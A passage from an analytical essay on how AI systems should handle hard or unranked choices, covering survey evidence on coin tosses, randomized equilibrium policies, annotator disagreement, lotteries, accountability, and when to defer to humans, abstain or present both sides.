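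Who was in the "hard choice" group is also in some doubt. In a companion study of 151 people, Reuter and Messerli added the remaining step of the small-improvement test by asking whether the discounted option was better than the same option without the discount. Of the 64 people who had a hard choice by the first measure, 38 said it was not. If they did not regard the discount as an improvement, its failure to decide the choice is no evidence that the options were unranked, since they may have thought the options equally good and the discount too small to matter. When a separate group of 103 people answered only this last question, between 85% and 91% said the discounted option was better, so the earlier questions had probably influenced the first group's answers. Reuter and Messerli conclude that people facing a hard choice need not meet every condition of the test. But the "hard choice"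 group probably included both people who found the options unranked and people who found them equal, so anyone who uses the test to tell these cases apart has reason to be cautious about the coin results.

The evidence on stakes is clearer. Reuter and Messerli asked 161 people to name two countries they could not rank as places to live, for either one year or 25 years. A coin toss seemed appropriate to 62 of the 83 people who imagined one year (75%), and still to 39 of the 78 who imagined 25 years (50%). Only the length of the stay differed, so the result supports Wang's distinction between holidays and life-changing decisions, at least as a description of what people think.

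The decisions were imaginary, and people might behave differently if a coin toss really determined whether they went to Sweden. Popular opinion also can't show that Chang is wrong about what people should do. Reuter and Messerli accept this, but think she should explain why so many people would be mistaken.

### Equal arguments, but no coin

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, found much stronger resistance to tossing a coin when lives were at stake. In their first experiment, an elderly woman and a young man both need the only place in intensive care after a car accident. The young man caused the accident but has longer to live. One group of students judged which patient there were stronger arguments for saving, or whether the arguments were equally strong. Another group chose between saving the woman, saving the man and tossing a coin. Later experiments used the same design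 with other stories.

| Decision | Students | Judged the arguments equal | Would toss a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last place in intensive care | 119 | 59% | 17% |
| The same, asked what was fairest | 90 | 76% | 36% |
| One kidney for two patients | 152 | 53% | 26% |
| Whose name comes first on an article | 127 | 42% | 30% |
| Theatre or concert | 159 | 42% | 52% |

In the three medical cases, far fewer students chose the coin than judged the arguments equal. The gap was not statistically significant for the article and disappeared for the evening out. Different students answered the two questions, so the figures don't show how many would have called the arguments equal and still refused the coin. But if the groups were alike, at least four in ten would have done so in the first experiment.

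Keren and Teigen tried several ways of making the coin more acceptable. Lowering the stakes a little did not help. With two intensive care places, offering 80% and 40% chances of survival, 29% of students chose the coin, compared with 31% in the original version. Making the deadlock more obvious did help. In an experiment with 314 students, the share choosing the coin rose from 23% in the basic version to 48% when the doctors on each side were described as very strong-minded, and to 40% when a third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea.

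This suggests that some people refuse the coin because they still hope to find a reason. If so, making the patients more alike should also have made a toss more acceptable, but it did not. On an acceptability scale from 0 to 10, students rated a toss between the elderly woman and the young man at 3.3, and a toss between two middle-aged women at 3.0.

In their subtitle, Keren and Teigen call coin tosses "inappropriate but fair". People may agree that two patients should have the same chance and still reject tossing a coin to choose between them. They also object more to an actual coin than to the principle of using a random device. But they may accept a coin as protection against a biased decision-maker, which fits the argument that chance keeps out bad reasons.

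The design distinguishes being undecided from being willing to toss a coin, but not equality from incomparability, because students who found the two patients incomparable had no better answer available than "equally strong". To detect the difference, Keren and Teigen would have had to improve one patient's prospects slightly and ask again.

### What a coin option reveals

If a survey lets people answer "flip a coin", do the remaining answers stay the same? In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked 15 questions about which of two patients should receive a kidney, giving each patient's age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 62 people could choose to flip a coin, and another 60 people had to name a patient. For each question, the "majority patient" is the one who received more votes.

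| | Majority patient | Minority patient | Flip a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin allowed | 581 | 74 | 275 |
| Coin not allowed | 751 | 149 | n/a |

People used the coin for 275 votes, or 30% of their answers. If they used it only when the patients seemed equivalent, and would have chosen at random without it, those votes would have split evenly between the two patients, and the majority patient's share of all votes would have been 77%. In the group without a coin, that share was 83%. Assuming the two groups were otherwise alike, about 71% of the coin votes would have gone to the majority patient if the coin had not been available. McElfresh and colleagues reject the equal split at the 1% level, but their test counts each vote separately even though each person cast 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that figure suggests.

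Annotators who would rather not decide may still lean one way when they have to pick an answer, and an equilibrium policy would reflect that lean as it would any other majority preference.

The lean doesn't prove that people found the patients incomparable, because a weak preference could also produce it. McElfresh and colleagues describe several models of why somebody might choose the coin. Each model gives a score S to the answers "first patient", "second patient" and "coin", and the probability of each answer is proportional to exp(S).

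In one model, people use the coin when the difference in value is small. Each patient's score is their advantage over the other, and the coin's score is fixed. If the first patient is ahead by 0.5 and the coin scores 1, a person chooses the coin 55% of the time, the first patient 33% and the second 12%. Without the coin, a person who kept deliberating until they named a patient would name the first 73% of the time.

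In another model, people use the coin when the patients' advantages conflict. Each patient's score is their difference from the other patient on the feature where they compare worst. Suppose the first patient is ahead by 1 on age and 0.5 on alcohol but behind by 0.8 on dependants. The first patient then scores −0.8 and the second −1. If the coin scores 0, the person chooses it 55% of the time, as before.

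The two models differ in how a small improvement to one option affects use of the coin. If the first patient is slightly younger, adding 0.2 to their advantage, the coin's share falls from 55% to 52% in the first model because the difference between the patients has grown. In the second, the conflict model, it rises to 57% because the first patient still has fewer dependants and the second patient now compares even worse on age. The conflict model therefore behaves more like someone choosing between unranked options. In other models, people choose the coin when both patients seem undeserving, or when both seem so deserving that turning either away is painful.

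*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tests language models on such dilemmas, says that hesitation and disagreement among people are pervasive even in controlled studies.

### Avoiding responsibility

People may also want to toss a coin to avoid deciding themselves. *Toss and Turn or Toss and Stop?* cites studies in which people preferred to hand over a decision when the options were very similar or all unattractive, when they feared regret or blame, or when they were choosing for somebody else. McElfresh and colleagues mention research in which people facing moral decisions did not want to "play god".

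If avoiding blame were the main motive, the coin should become more popular as the stakes rise. Reuter and Messerli found that it became less popular when the choice was about a move abroad, and Keren and Teigen found it less popular for a medical emergency than for an evening out. This may be because a coin protects people poorly from blame. Keren and Teigen describe a New York judge who tossed a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail. The critics who had the judge censured objected only to how the judge had chosen the sentence. Shao makes a similar point with Harvey Dent, the Batman villain who tosses a coin to decide whether to kill. People blame Dent rather than the coin, because he decided to use it and chose what each side would mean.

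A coin can still influence serious decisions. In a 2020 online study by Steven Levitt, people who couldn't make up their minds about a decision in their own lives saw a virtual coin flip. When Levitt contacted them two and six months later, those whose flip had favored a change were more likely to have made one. Unlike the survey participants, these people had real decisions to make. But they had sought out the coin, so the study can't show how common it is to be willing to use one. It also doesn't show whether they found their options equal, found them unranked, or wanted someone else to decide.

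Charging a small fee for the toss would separate some of these motives. Someone who finds the options equally good has no reason to pay, since picking one is free, but someone who wants to escape responsibility might. Offering to let a stranger decide for the same fee would then show whether that person values chance itself or only wants to avoid deciding.

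## Does randomizing hide the conflict or record it?

Someone who asks a model with a mixed policy whether to take a job abroad gets one recommendation, with no sign that the model could as easily have given another. Unlike someone who tosses a coin, they can't tell from the result that chance decided. Critics can object that this hides the conflict in the annotators' judgments. Halpern and colleagues describe the mixture more favourably. They write that when majorities form a cycle, the equilibrium spreads its probability over the competing responses, so "the target itself records the unresolved disagreement".

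Randomizing can both record the conflict and hide it, because the target is a set of probabilities and a user sees only one draw from it. How much people can learn about the conflict depends on their access to the model.

### What a user, an auditor and a developer can learn

A user can't learn from a single answer whether the model mixes. Suppose a user thinks there is a 30% chance that the model picks between "go" and "stay" as if by a fair coin toss. Otherwise, the user expects it always to give the same answer, and thinks either answer is equally likely. Getting "go" rules out a model that always gives "stay", but the chance of a coin toss is still 30%. Asking again would help. For example, if a model gives three answers with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%, two draws differ 64% of the time. But a user who gets two opposite recommendations may just conclude that the model is unreliable.

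An auditor, such as a regulator or an outside researcher, can give the model the same prompt many times. Fourteen samples are enough for a 95% chance of seeing an answer with a probability of 20%, but an answer with a probability of 1% takes 299. Measuring the probabilities takes more samples. An estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points after 100 samples and about three after 1,000. The auditor also has to use the same sampling temperature that users get.

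Even a perfect count would not show whether the variation came from a cycle or from the penalty. It also would not show whether a model that always says "go" learned from unanimous annotators or from a 51 to 49 split.

The developer also has the preference model and the annotators' comparisons, and can check them directly for a cycle. But Halpern and colleagues note that developers of many prominent systems discard part of this evidence before training, keeping only the majority's verdict and treating the rest as noise. A 51 to 49 split then looks the same as a unanimous vote, and any cycle among three options gives each option a probability of one third.

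### What the weights leave out

Even if the developer keeps every percentage, the percentages don't show who disagrees with whom. Here are two groups of 20 annotators:

| Ranking, best first | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 | 4 |
| B, C, A | 3 | 8 |
| C, A, B | 3 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 5 | 0 |

In both groups, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 55% prefer C to A, so the equilibrium policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. But in the first group, 14 of the 20 annotators rank B second, so B might be a compromise that most of them could accept. In the second, eight rank B first and eight rank it last. A developer who sees only that B has a probability of 20% can't tell whether B is a possible compromise or an answer that divides the annotators.

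Engineers could distinguish the two groups by keeping each annotator's comparisons together. Five people in the first group prefer both C to B and B to A, while nobody in the second group does. Engineers still would not know why the annotators disagree. An annotator may have rejected "go" because they believe family comes first, or because they misunderstood the father's illness.

A reward model also settles the conflict, but leaves less evidence of a cycle. If annotators from either group compared every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit would score A about 0.07 above B, and B about 0.07 above C. These scores predict that 53% of annotators prefer A to C, but 55% actually prefer C to A. The cycle doesn't appear in the scores, and a policy that maximises them always outputs A. Halpern and colleagues object that such training sets the trade-offs between competing values while obscuring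 how.

For a close vote between two answers, the reward model's scores are more informative than the equilibrium probabilities. If "go" wins 51 to 49, the reward model scores it 0.04 above "stay", and the developer can see from the small gap that the vote was close. The equilibrium policy gives "go" a probability of 100%, as it would after a unanimous vote. Mixing therefore records only disagreement that leaves no Condorcet winner, and only people who can examine the probabilities can see that record.

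### Conflicts that annotators settle unannounced

Many conflicts are hidden before anyone trains a policy. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) studies "alignment discretion", the freedom annotators have to decide which response is better. The paper compares it with the discretion of judges, who also have to apply broad principles that sometimes conflict.

They used two public datasets in which people had compared pairs of responses, mostly with safety in mind. The language model GPT-4o judged which response in each pair better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful and rejecting cruelty, or whether there was no clear difference. In 15% to 20% of pairs, the principles favoured different responses, so the annotators had to put one principle ahead of another. The datasets don't include the annotators' reasons for their choices.

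Buyl and colleagues reconstructed the annotators' priorities by counting how often each principle won when it conflicted with another. In Anthropic's dataset, annotators gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty, and the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech. No principle won every time, which could mean that annotators weighed each case carefully or that they were inconsistent.

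Buyl and colleagues summarised the results by giving each principle a single score with a Bradley-Terry-type formula. Like a reward model's scores, these would hide any cycle among the principles.

Annotators also chose against the principles when there was no conflict. When at least one principle favoured a response and none opposed it, they chose the other response in 29% of cases in Anthropic's dataset and 14% in the other dataset. Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. That may be too harsh, because GPT-4o could have misjudged some responses, and annotators may have had good reasons not on the list of principles.

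Models did not reliably learn the annotators' priorities. Buyl and colleagues trained two reward models on each dataset, and these ordered between 14% and 21% of pairs of principles differently from the annotators. Language models trained on those rewards ordered between 44% and 71% of pairs differently, when a random order would give about 50% on average. The language models had scored nearly as badly before this training, so it had not transferred the annotators' priorities to them. However, each model was tested on choosing the better of two responses, and the answers it writes itself might follow different priorities.

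A conflict between principles doesn't show that two responses are unranked. Wang gives the example of one principle that favours more apples and another that favours more oranges. The first favours a basket of three apples and four oranges, and the second favours a basket of one apple and seven oranges, but a shopper may still prefer one basket or find them equally good.

### When arbitrariness wrongs someone

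A user who finds out about the random draw might complain that the answer was arbitrary. The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman doubt that arbitrariness by itself wrongs anyone. Suppose an employer interviews only applicants who wear purple shoelaces. This is a poor way to find good staff, but the employer has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests efficiently. An employer who rejects applicants because of their race does wrong them, but because the reason is bad, not because it is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman also allow that an employer may wrong applicants by breaking a promise about how it will choose.

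They worry that when many employers use the same screening software, an applicant it misjudges may be unable to find work anywhere. Such a serious harm needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule cannot provide one. They recommend making screening less uniform, partly by adding randomness.

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) developed this proposal in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*. If four employers each interview the top quarter of applicants on the same ranking, 75% of applicants get no interview. If each employer instead drew a quarter of applicants independently at random, about 32% would get none (0.75⁴). But that lottery would ignore qualifications, so Jain and colleagues suggest giving people with stronger claims, in Broome's sense, a greater chance. Another option is to give some places to the strongest candidates and hold a lottery for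 the rest among those near the cut-off.

They tested the second option on the records of 78,294 unemployed people in Switzerland. The aim was to select for help the quarter most likely to remain unemployed for at least a year. Choosing the people with the highest predicted risk was right 63.3% of the time. Allocating half the places by lottery among people near the cut-off reduced this by less than one percentage point. The drop was small because the predictions were already uncertain.

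A popular language model can also repeat one mistake across many decisions. Suppose a million users ask about the same kind of choice, and there is a 49% chance that "go" is the worse advice for all of them. A model that always says "go" misadvises either everyone or nobody, and 490,000 people on average. A model that gives each answer half the time misadvises about 500,000 people, whichever answer is worse. Randomizing increases the expected number of mistakes slightly but rules out a universal one. This could be worthwhile if universal mistakes do extra damage, for example because nobody has experience of the alternative.

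The equilibrium policy does not provide this protection when annotators are split 51 to 49. The case for lotteries is also hard to apply to personal advice. Jain and colleagues limit their proposal to scarce goods and reject random verdicts in criminal trials, where a court must judge each defendant separately. Advice about a sick father is like a verdict because it should depend on the user's own circumstances.

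Jain and colleagues also argue that ordinary human inconsistency can't replace a deliberate lottery. Judges disagree with one another and with their own past decisions, which makes their mistakes less uniform. But nothing ensures that the resulting chances match people's claims, and shared biases can still concentrate bad outcomes on the same groups. The probabilities in an equilibrium policy don't match people's claims either.

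### Chance and accountability

The physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum defends randomness for a different reason in *Randomness*, a discussion on the website of the French telecoms company Orange. His example is a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. He argues that any formula for choosing the victim would be morally flawed, and that programming one into the car would make the machine a moral agent. A random draw leaves judgments of good and bad to humans, though it doesn't remove the harm. Grinbaum thinks the draw only has to appear random to users, and that the approach depends entirely on their trust in the procedure.

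Users of a mixed policy can hardly trust a procedure they don't know about. The policy doesn't leave moral judgment to humans in Grinbaum's sense either. Its probabilities come from annotators' values and engineers' choice of payoff, and giving one answer a 40% chance and another no chance already judges them. Apparent randomness is also a weak basis for trust, since a developer could secretly favour one answer. If the developer recorded the seed, the number from which software generates its random choices, an auditor could repeat the draw to check it.

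Wang considers it a drawback that randomizing cuts the causal chain from an agent's internal states to its actions, and so "partially releases agents from their accountability". Wang acknowledges that this matters only if AI agents can be accountable, which most philosophers doubt.

If they can't, it is more natural to hold the developer accountable, and chance is a poor excuse. A policy that gives B with 20% probability will almost certainly give it to between 198,000 and 202,000 of a million users. The developer can't predict which users will get B, but can predict roughly how many will, and chose the training method that set that number.

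Accountability also involves giving reasons. Buyl and colleagues draw on legal theorists who hold that judges should base decisions on principles and treat similar cases alike. Courts develop precedents gradually, which leaves time for review and correction, whereas a model can repeat a questionable judgment in millions of conversations at once. A mixed policy may give two users in the same situation opposite advice, each with a sensible argument. Those arguments show that each answer is defensible, but an honest explanation of why one user was told to go and the other to stay would have to mention the random draw.

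*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) makes a broader objection. If values have no common measure, a system that has to act must weight them anyway, ask a human each time, or break the tie arbitrarily. Spizzirri equates the last option with "abandoning the claim to value-alignment". That goes too far, because a system can use people's values to exclude bad answers and leave only the choice among the remaining ones to chance. But equilibrium policies do take the first option and weight the values, since their odds come from counting every annotator's vote equally, whichever value lay behind it.

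Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that such decisions are political, and that developers should create ways for the people affected to object and have the system changed, rather than settle the decisions on their behalf. Randomizing can make objections harder to raise. If a model always recommends going, people who disagree can see what they are objecting to. If its advice varies, each user sees only their own answer, and outsiders can't easily challenge the odds unless the developer publishes them, along with the annotators' percentages and the payoff used to calculate them.

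## When is it better to ask a human, abstain or show both sides?

Instead of choosing randomly between "go" and "stay", a model could hand the decision to a person (deferral), decline to choose (abstention), or set out the case for each option. But people would find constant deferral and abstention useless, so the model first needs a way to recognise which choices are hard.

A system can't just flag every conflict between values, because some are easy to resolve. In an example from Wang, a piece of cake has something in its favour that preventing the Holocaust lacks, but nobody finds the choice between them hard.

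### Reward models that have to agree

Wang's own suggestion is an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs a program combines. Most ensembles take a vote, but this one requires unanimity:

1. Engineers build several reward models that pursue the same objectives but weight them slightly differently. Each set of weights is one that a reasonable person could hold.
2. Each reward model scores both options.
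3. If every model scores the same option higher, the system prefers that option. If every model reports a tie, the system is indifferent.
4. If the models disagree, the system treats the choice as hard.

Wang gives no numbers for the holiday example, but we can work through it with two reward models. Suppose Lisbon scores 7 out of 10 for cost and 4 for architecture, and Barcelona scores 4 for cost and 8 for architecture. The first model weights cost at 0.7 and architecture at 0.3, while the second weights each at 0.5.

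| Lisbon's offer | First model, Lisbon to Barcelona | Second model, Lisbon to Barcelona | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original (cost score 7) | 6.1 to 5.2 | 5.5 to 6.0 | Hard choice |
| Slightly cheaper flight (7.5) | 6.45 to 5.2 | 5.75 to 6.0 | Hard choice |
| Much cheaper flight (9) | 7.5 to 5.2 | 6.5 to 6.0 | Lisbon |

Both models rate the slightly cheaper flight as an improvement, but only the much cheaper flight decides the choice between the cities, so the cities pass the small-improvement test.

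The result depends on which weights the engineers allow. Lisbon's original offer wins whenever cost has a weight above 0.57. If the permissible weights ran only from 0.6 to 0.7, the models would all choose Lisbon and there would be no hard choice. If the weights ran from 0.2 to 0.9, the models would be divided even with the much cheaper flight. Somebody has to decide how far reasonable people may differ, because the ensemble provides no way to determine that.

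The reason the models disagree also matters. Wang distinguishes the ensemble, which is meant for cases where no single set of weights is correct, from robust optimisation, a technique for choosing well when the correct weights are unknown. But the scores look the same in either case. If engineers trained each reward model on a different sample of annotators' choices, the models might disagree only because the samples were small, and the system would treat a lack of data as a hard choice.

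The ensemble also tends to classify equally good options as hard choices. In the example, both models produce a tie only if the cities have the same scores for both cost and architecture. Such a system would therefore refer some choices to people that could be settled by a coin flip.

Wang presents the ensemble as a conceptual exploration. Nobody has tested it in this form, and Wang expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single reward model. Asking a language model to label choices as hard would be cheaper. Wang accepts that this is possible in theory but doubts the available data are good enough to make it reliable.

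### Should AI settle hard choices at all?

Goodman (2021) argues in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* that AI cannot and should not settle hard choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. Two numbers are either equal or one is larger, but options on a par are not equal and neither is better, so no such formula can represent them. Goodman bases the claim that AI should not settle hard choices on Chang's view of commitment, which holds that people partly decide who they are when they settle a hard choice. A machine can't do that for them.

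Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that should treat men and women fairly. If 60 of 100 female applicants and 40 of 100 male applicants are suitable, an algorithm that recommends exactly those people gives every suitable applicant the same chance, but it recommends 60% of the women and only 40% of the men. To recommend half of each group, it would have to turn away ten suitable women and recommend ten unsuitable men. Goodman counts more than twenty definitions of fairness in the literature and holds that some of them are on a par. People therefore have to commit to one before an algorithm can apply it.

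The conflict between two definitions doesn't prove that they are on a par, since one may be clearly better for a particular job. The argument about numbers applies only to systems with a single objective function. Wang's ensemble has several, so it could at least detect a hard choice, though whether a machine should then settle that choice is a separate question.

Software already decides who qualifies for a mortgage, and in her 2024 chapter *Human in the Loop!*, Chang expects it to make many more decisions for people. She therefore wants engineers to design systems that recognise hard choices and bring in a human at exactly those points.

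Chang objects to tossing a coin between options on a par, unless there is an outside reason such as lack of time, and her objection applies to machines too. She does not object to a coin toss when the options are incomparable, their ranking is vague, or the chooser is uncertain. Predicting what the person would commit to is no substitute for the commitment itself. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, an account of a lecture Chang gave in 2025, a machine that acted on such a prediction would become misaligned with a person who had not made the commitment.

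This argument for referral works only if hard choices are cases of parity. Someone who explains them by incomparability or vagueness could accept Chang's rules and still let the machine toss a coin. Disagreement among an ensemble's reward models can't show which explanation is right, because it would look the same under all three.

Chang has another argument that doesn't depend on parity. In *Ruth Chang*, a 2026 interview in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she compares AI systems to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. Each choice might be good, but the child loses something by not making it, and this would be true even if the careers were equally good. The argument is a strong reason to let the user decide whether to leave a sick father, but not a reason for a self-driving car to ask its passenger which lane to take.

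Chang now leads a one-year project, funded by the public funder UK Research and Innovation, to turn her proposal into software. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes simplified "toy" models and two applications. In the first, for recruitment, the system would flag a hard choice between candidates, and the hiring committee would clarify which values matter most. The committee's answer would also change how the algorithm treats later candidates. The other is an app for personal decisions, which the team is prototyping with language models. It is meant to identify whether a user's choice is hard, go through the values at stake, and ask what the user might commit to.

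The Faculty's description covers aims and prototypes but gives no figures for how well either tool recognises hard choices. Those figures would be especially useful for the app, which has to do what Wang doubts language models can do reliably. Goodman is leading an early-stage project, also with Chang, on algorithms that would help senior military commanders recognise hard choices.

Letting an answer change the algorithm has its own risk, because the answer then affects later decisions. In the holiday example, a traveller who commits to saving money could drop the second reward model, and the system would then recommend Lisbon without asking. That saves time, but the traveller may have been short of money only that month. In recruitment, a committee's choice of the more productive of two candidates in March would affect people who apply in June.

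### When an assistant should defer

Benavoli and colleagues study a game in which an assistant has a proposal that might improve on the status quo. The assistant can carry it out, do nothing, or defer to a person, who can accept or stop it.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows why deferring can be better when the person can rank all the options. The status quo is worth 0, and the assistant thinks the proposal is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6 to the person.

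- Carrying out the proposal is worth 2 on average.
- Doing nothing is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth 5, because the person accepts the proposal if it is good and stops it if it is bad.

If the person decides wrongly 30% of the time, deferring is worth 2.6, which is still better than acting. At 40%, deferring is worth 1.8, and acting is better. If the assistant already knew the proposal's value, it would gain nothing by deferring, and would do worse if the person were unreliable.

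Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the assistant learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. Assistants that kept a single best estimate of what the person wanted never deferred. This supports their view that an assistant must represent its own uncertainty to stay under human supervision.

Incomparable options require a different model of the person. Benavoli and colleagues give the person several utility functions, which might stand for career and family, and let the person answer "both" when neither option is better. In one simulation, their software learned two hidden utility functions from 100 such choices. Their definition of incomparability matches Wang's if each utility function stands for a permissible overall ranking. But it is too broad if the functions stand for separate values, because every trade-off then counts as incomparable, including the one with the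 cake.

They then prove that deferring to a rational person is never dominated, meaning the assistant cannot do better by acting or by doing nothing. The proof assumes the person keeps the status quo unless the proposal is better.

A guarantee that a choice is never dominated is weaker than a guarantee that it is best. For example, a proposal might be certain to add 4 to the person's first utility and equally likely to add 4 to the second or subtract 4 from it. If it adds to both, the person accepts. If it subtracts from the second, the options are incomparable and the person keeps the status quo.

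| Assistant's decision | Average change in first utility | Average change in second utility |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the proposal | 4 | 0 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Defer | 2 | 2 |

Deferring is better than doing nothing, but only one of the two utilities ranks it above acting. The theorem therefore allows the assistant to defer without requiring it to. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, deferring is always dominated for an assistant with no uncertainty. For an uncertain assistant, whether deferring is dominated depends on the case.

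The assumption about the status quo matters a great deal for the user with a sick father. This user has not yet left, so if "go" and "stay" are unranked, the rule always ends with staying. Somebody with the same values who had already moved abroad would stay abroad. A coin toss would at least make either choice possible. The model also includes only one person, so it can't account for what the father wants or for disagreement among annotators.

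### What referral costs

Asking takes time and attention. When Benavoli and colleagues add a penalty for each message, an assistant with no uncertainty never defers, even to a perfectly rational person. An uncertain assistant defers only if the expected gain exceeds the penalty. In the first example above, deferring was worth 5 and acting was worth 2, so acting would be better than asking if the penalty were more than 3.

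Sometimes there is no time to ask. A car on a motorway travels about 150 metres in the five seconds a passenger might need to look up and answer. Wang points out that a self-driving car that handed back every hard choice would defeat its purpose and create serious hazards. The same is probably true of automated trading and some medical and military systems.

People can often settle such trade-offs in advance. Wang describes a study in which Dimitris Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules for allocating donated livers. Sharing livers over longer distances reaches sicker patients but takes more time, which can damage the organ. The simulations showed which rules were worse than another rule on some measures and better on none. The researchers left the choice among the remaining rules to policymakers. Once policymakers have chosen a rule, software can rank the patients as soon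 as a liver becomes available, so nobody has to weigh the trade-off again while a patient waits.

This works when cases are similar enough for one rule to cover them. Requests for personal advice vary much more, and the number of requests is also a problem. If a popular model received a million requests a day and referred 1% of them to human reviewers, 10,000 cases would arrive daily. At six minutes each, reviewing them would take 125 people eight hours. Benavoli and colleagues expect referrals to become more frequent when assistants allow for incomparable options, because several utility functions are harder to estimate than one.

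The human may have no ranking either. The user with the sick father asked the model because they couldn't decide, so just returning the question doesn't help them. Wang and Chang both think people can often resolve a hard choice by deliberating until they form a preference. A user might do that over several weeks, but a reviewer with six minutes will probably pick without deliberating. Referral then replaces the model's random draw with a choice based on the reviewer's habits, which might be worse than flipping a fair coin.

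Referring a decision to a human also doesn't ensure that the right person makes it. The user has the best claim to decide about their own career, but the father has to live with the result and isn't consulted. In recruitment, candidates bear the consequences of the employer's commitment. If the answers also retrain the system, whoever answers first or most often sets the weights for everybody else.

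Abstaining avoids these questions only if nothing happens in the meantime. If the job offer expires on Friday, a user still waiting for advice on Saturday has in effect decided to stay. If a hospital's system does not choose between two patients for the last intensive care bed, and nobody else does, the bed stays empty, which is worse than giving it to either patient. Abstaining makes most sense when waiting does little harm and new information or a better option might turn up.

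### Setting out both sides

When someone asks a model for advice, the obvious person to defer to is the user. Showing both sides leaves the decision to them and helps them think it through. If a user is choosing between a distant job and staying near their father, the model could explain what the job would make possible, what the father might need over the next year, and how the answer changes if the user can fly home every month. Two users in the same position would get the same answer, and both would learn that there was a conflict.

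Such an answer doesn't help a system that has to act, such as a car. It can also mislead by presenting a settled question as an open one. A reader commenting on the forum post *On OpenAI's Model Spec* argues that vaguely presenting both sides isn't good enough when the stakes are high, and recommends making models keenly aware of the difference between facts and values. In the case of the sick father, a model would state his prognosis and the price of flights plainly, and present both sides only on how much a career should count against time with him.

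Equilibrium training can produce a both-sides answer, because it treats that answer as one more response for annotators to compare. Whether it does so may depend on a handful of people. In this example, three annotators out of a hundred move the both-sides answer from second place to first:

| Ranking, best first | Annotators before | Annotators after |
|---|---|---|
| go, both sides, stay | 51 | 48 |
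| both sides, go, stay | 0 | 3 |
| stay, both sides, go | 49 | 49 |

At first, "go" beats each of the other answers by 51 to 49, so the equilibrium policy always recommends going. After the change, the both-sides answer beats "go" by 52 to 48 and "stay" by 51 to 49, so the policy always shows both sides.

The order of the two sides might influence the user, much as the position of an answer on a screen can influence an annotator. A model could randomize the order, which would spread any advantage evenly while still showing everyone both sides.

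OpenAI's published rules favour answers of this kind on contested questions. On October 29, 2026, the company updated its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), models should still approach questions objectively. They may adopt a particular perspective if a user or developer explicitly asks, but not because they think the person would like to hear it.

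In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi reproduces an example from the spec. A user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision that limits deference to government agencies. The approved answer explains how supporters and critics see the decision, while the rejected one adopts a Democratic slant the user didn't ask for.

Under the Model Spec, models should help users make their own personal decisions, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A model can still make a recommendation. In an example described by Infobae, a model comparing job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states these assumptions and lets the person correct them. In Wang's ensemble, a stated priority would rule out some weightings, and the remaining reward models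 might then agree.

According to a passage that thezvi quotes, the model should also help users reflect, but not treat its prediction of what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made. Chang would agree, since she thinks only an actual commitment can settle a hard choice. Telling one user to go and the next to stay under a mixed policy, without mentioning the alternative to either, would fit badly with these rules. CNA notes that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow them.

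Anthropic also guides its models with a document it calls a constitution. According to thezvi, it emphasises character and virtue, whereas the Model Spec relies on principles and rules of action. The constitution's approach presumably leaves more to the model's judgment, including whether a question is contested.

The table shows when each response to an unranked pair is most suitable, assuming that the system has already excluded clearly worse options.

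| | Randomizing | Deferring to a human | Abstaining | Showing both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | Low, or high if people have equal claims to something scarce | High enough to justify the cost of asking | High, if a wrong choice would do more harm than waiting | Moderate or high |
| Speed | Works instantly | Needs time, unless people set a rule in advance | Works instantly but postpones the decision | Needs time for the user to read and think |
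| Reversibility | Best if people can easily undo the result | Suits decisions that are hard to undo | Only suitable if the options remain open | Suits decisions that are hard to undo |
| Repetition | Can share out results over time, but repeated draws for one person may conflict | Better to ask once about a rule than every time | Favours the status quo each time | Gives consistent answers |
| Who bears the result | Several people with equal claims | Someone the system can ask, or people whom the decision-maker properly represents | People whom a delay would not harm | Mainly the user |
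| Example | Where colleagues have lunch | Which rule to use for allocating livers | An investment that can wait until next month | Whether to leave a sick father for a job |
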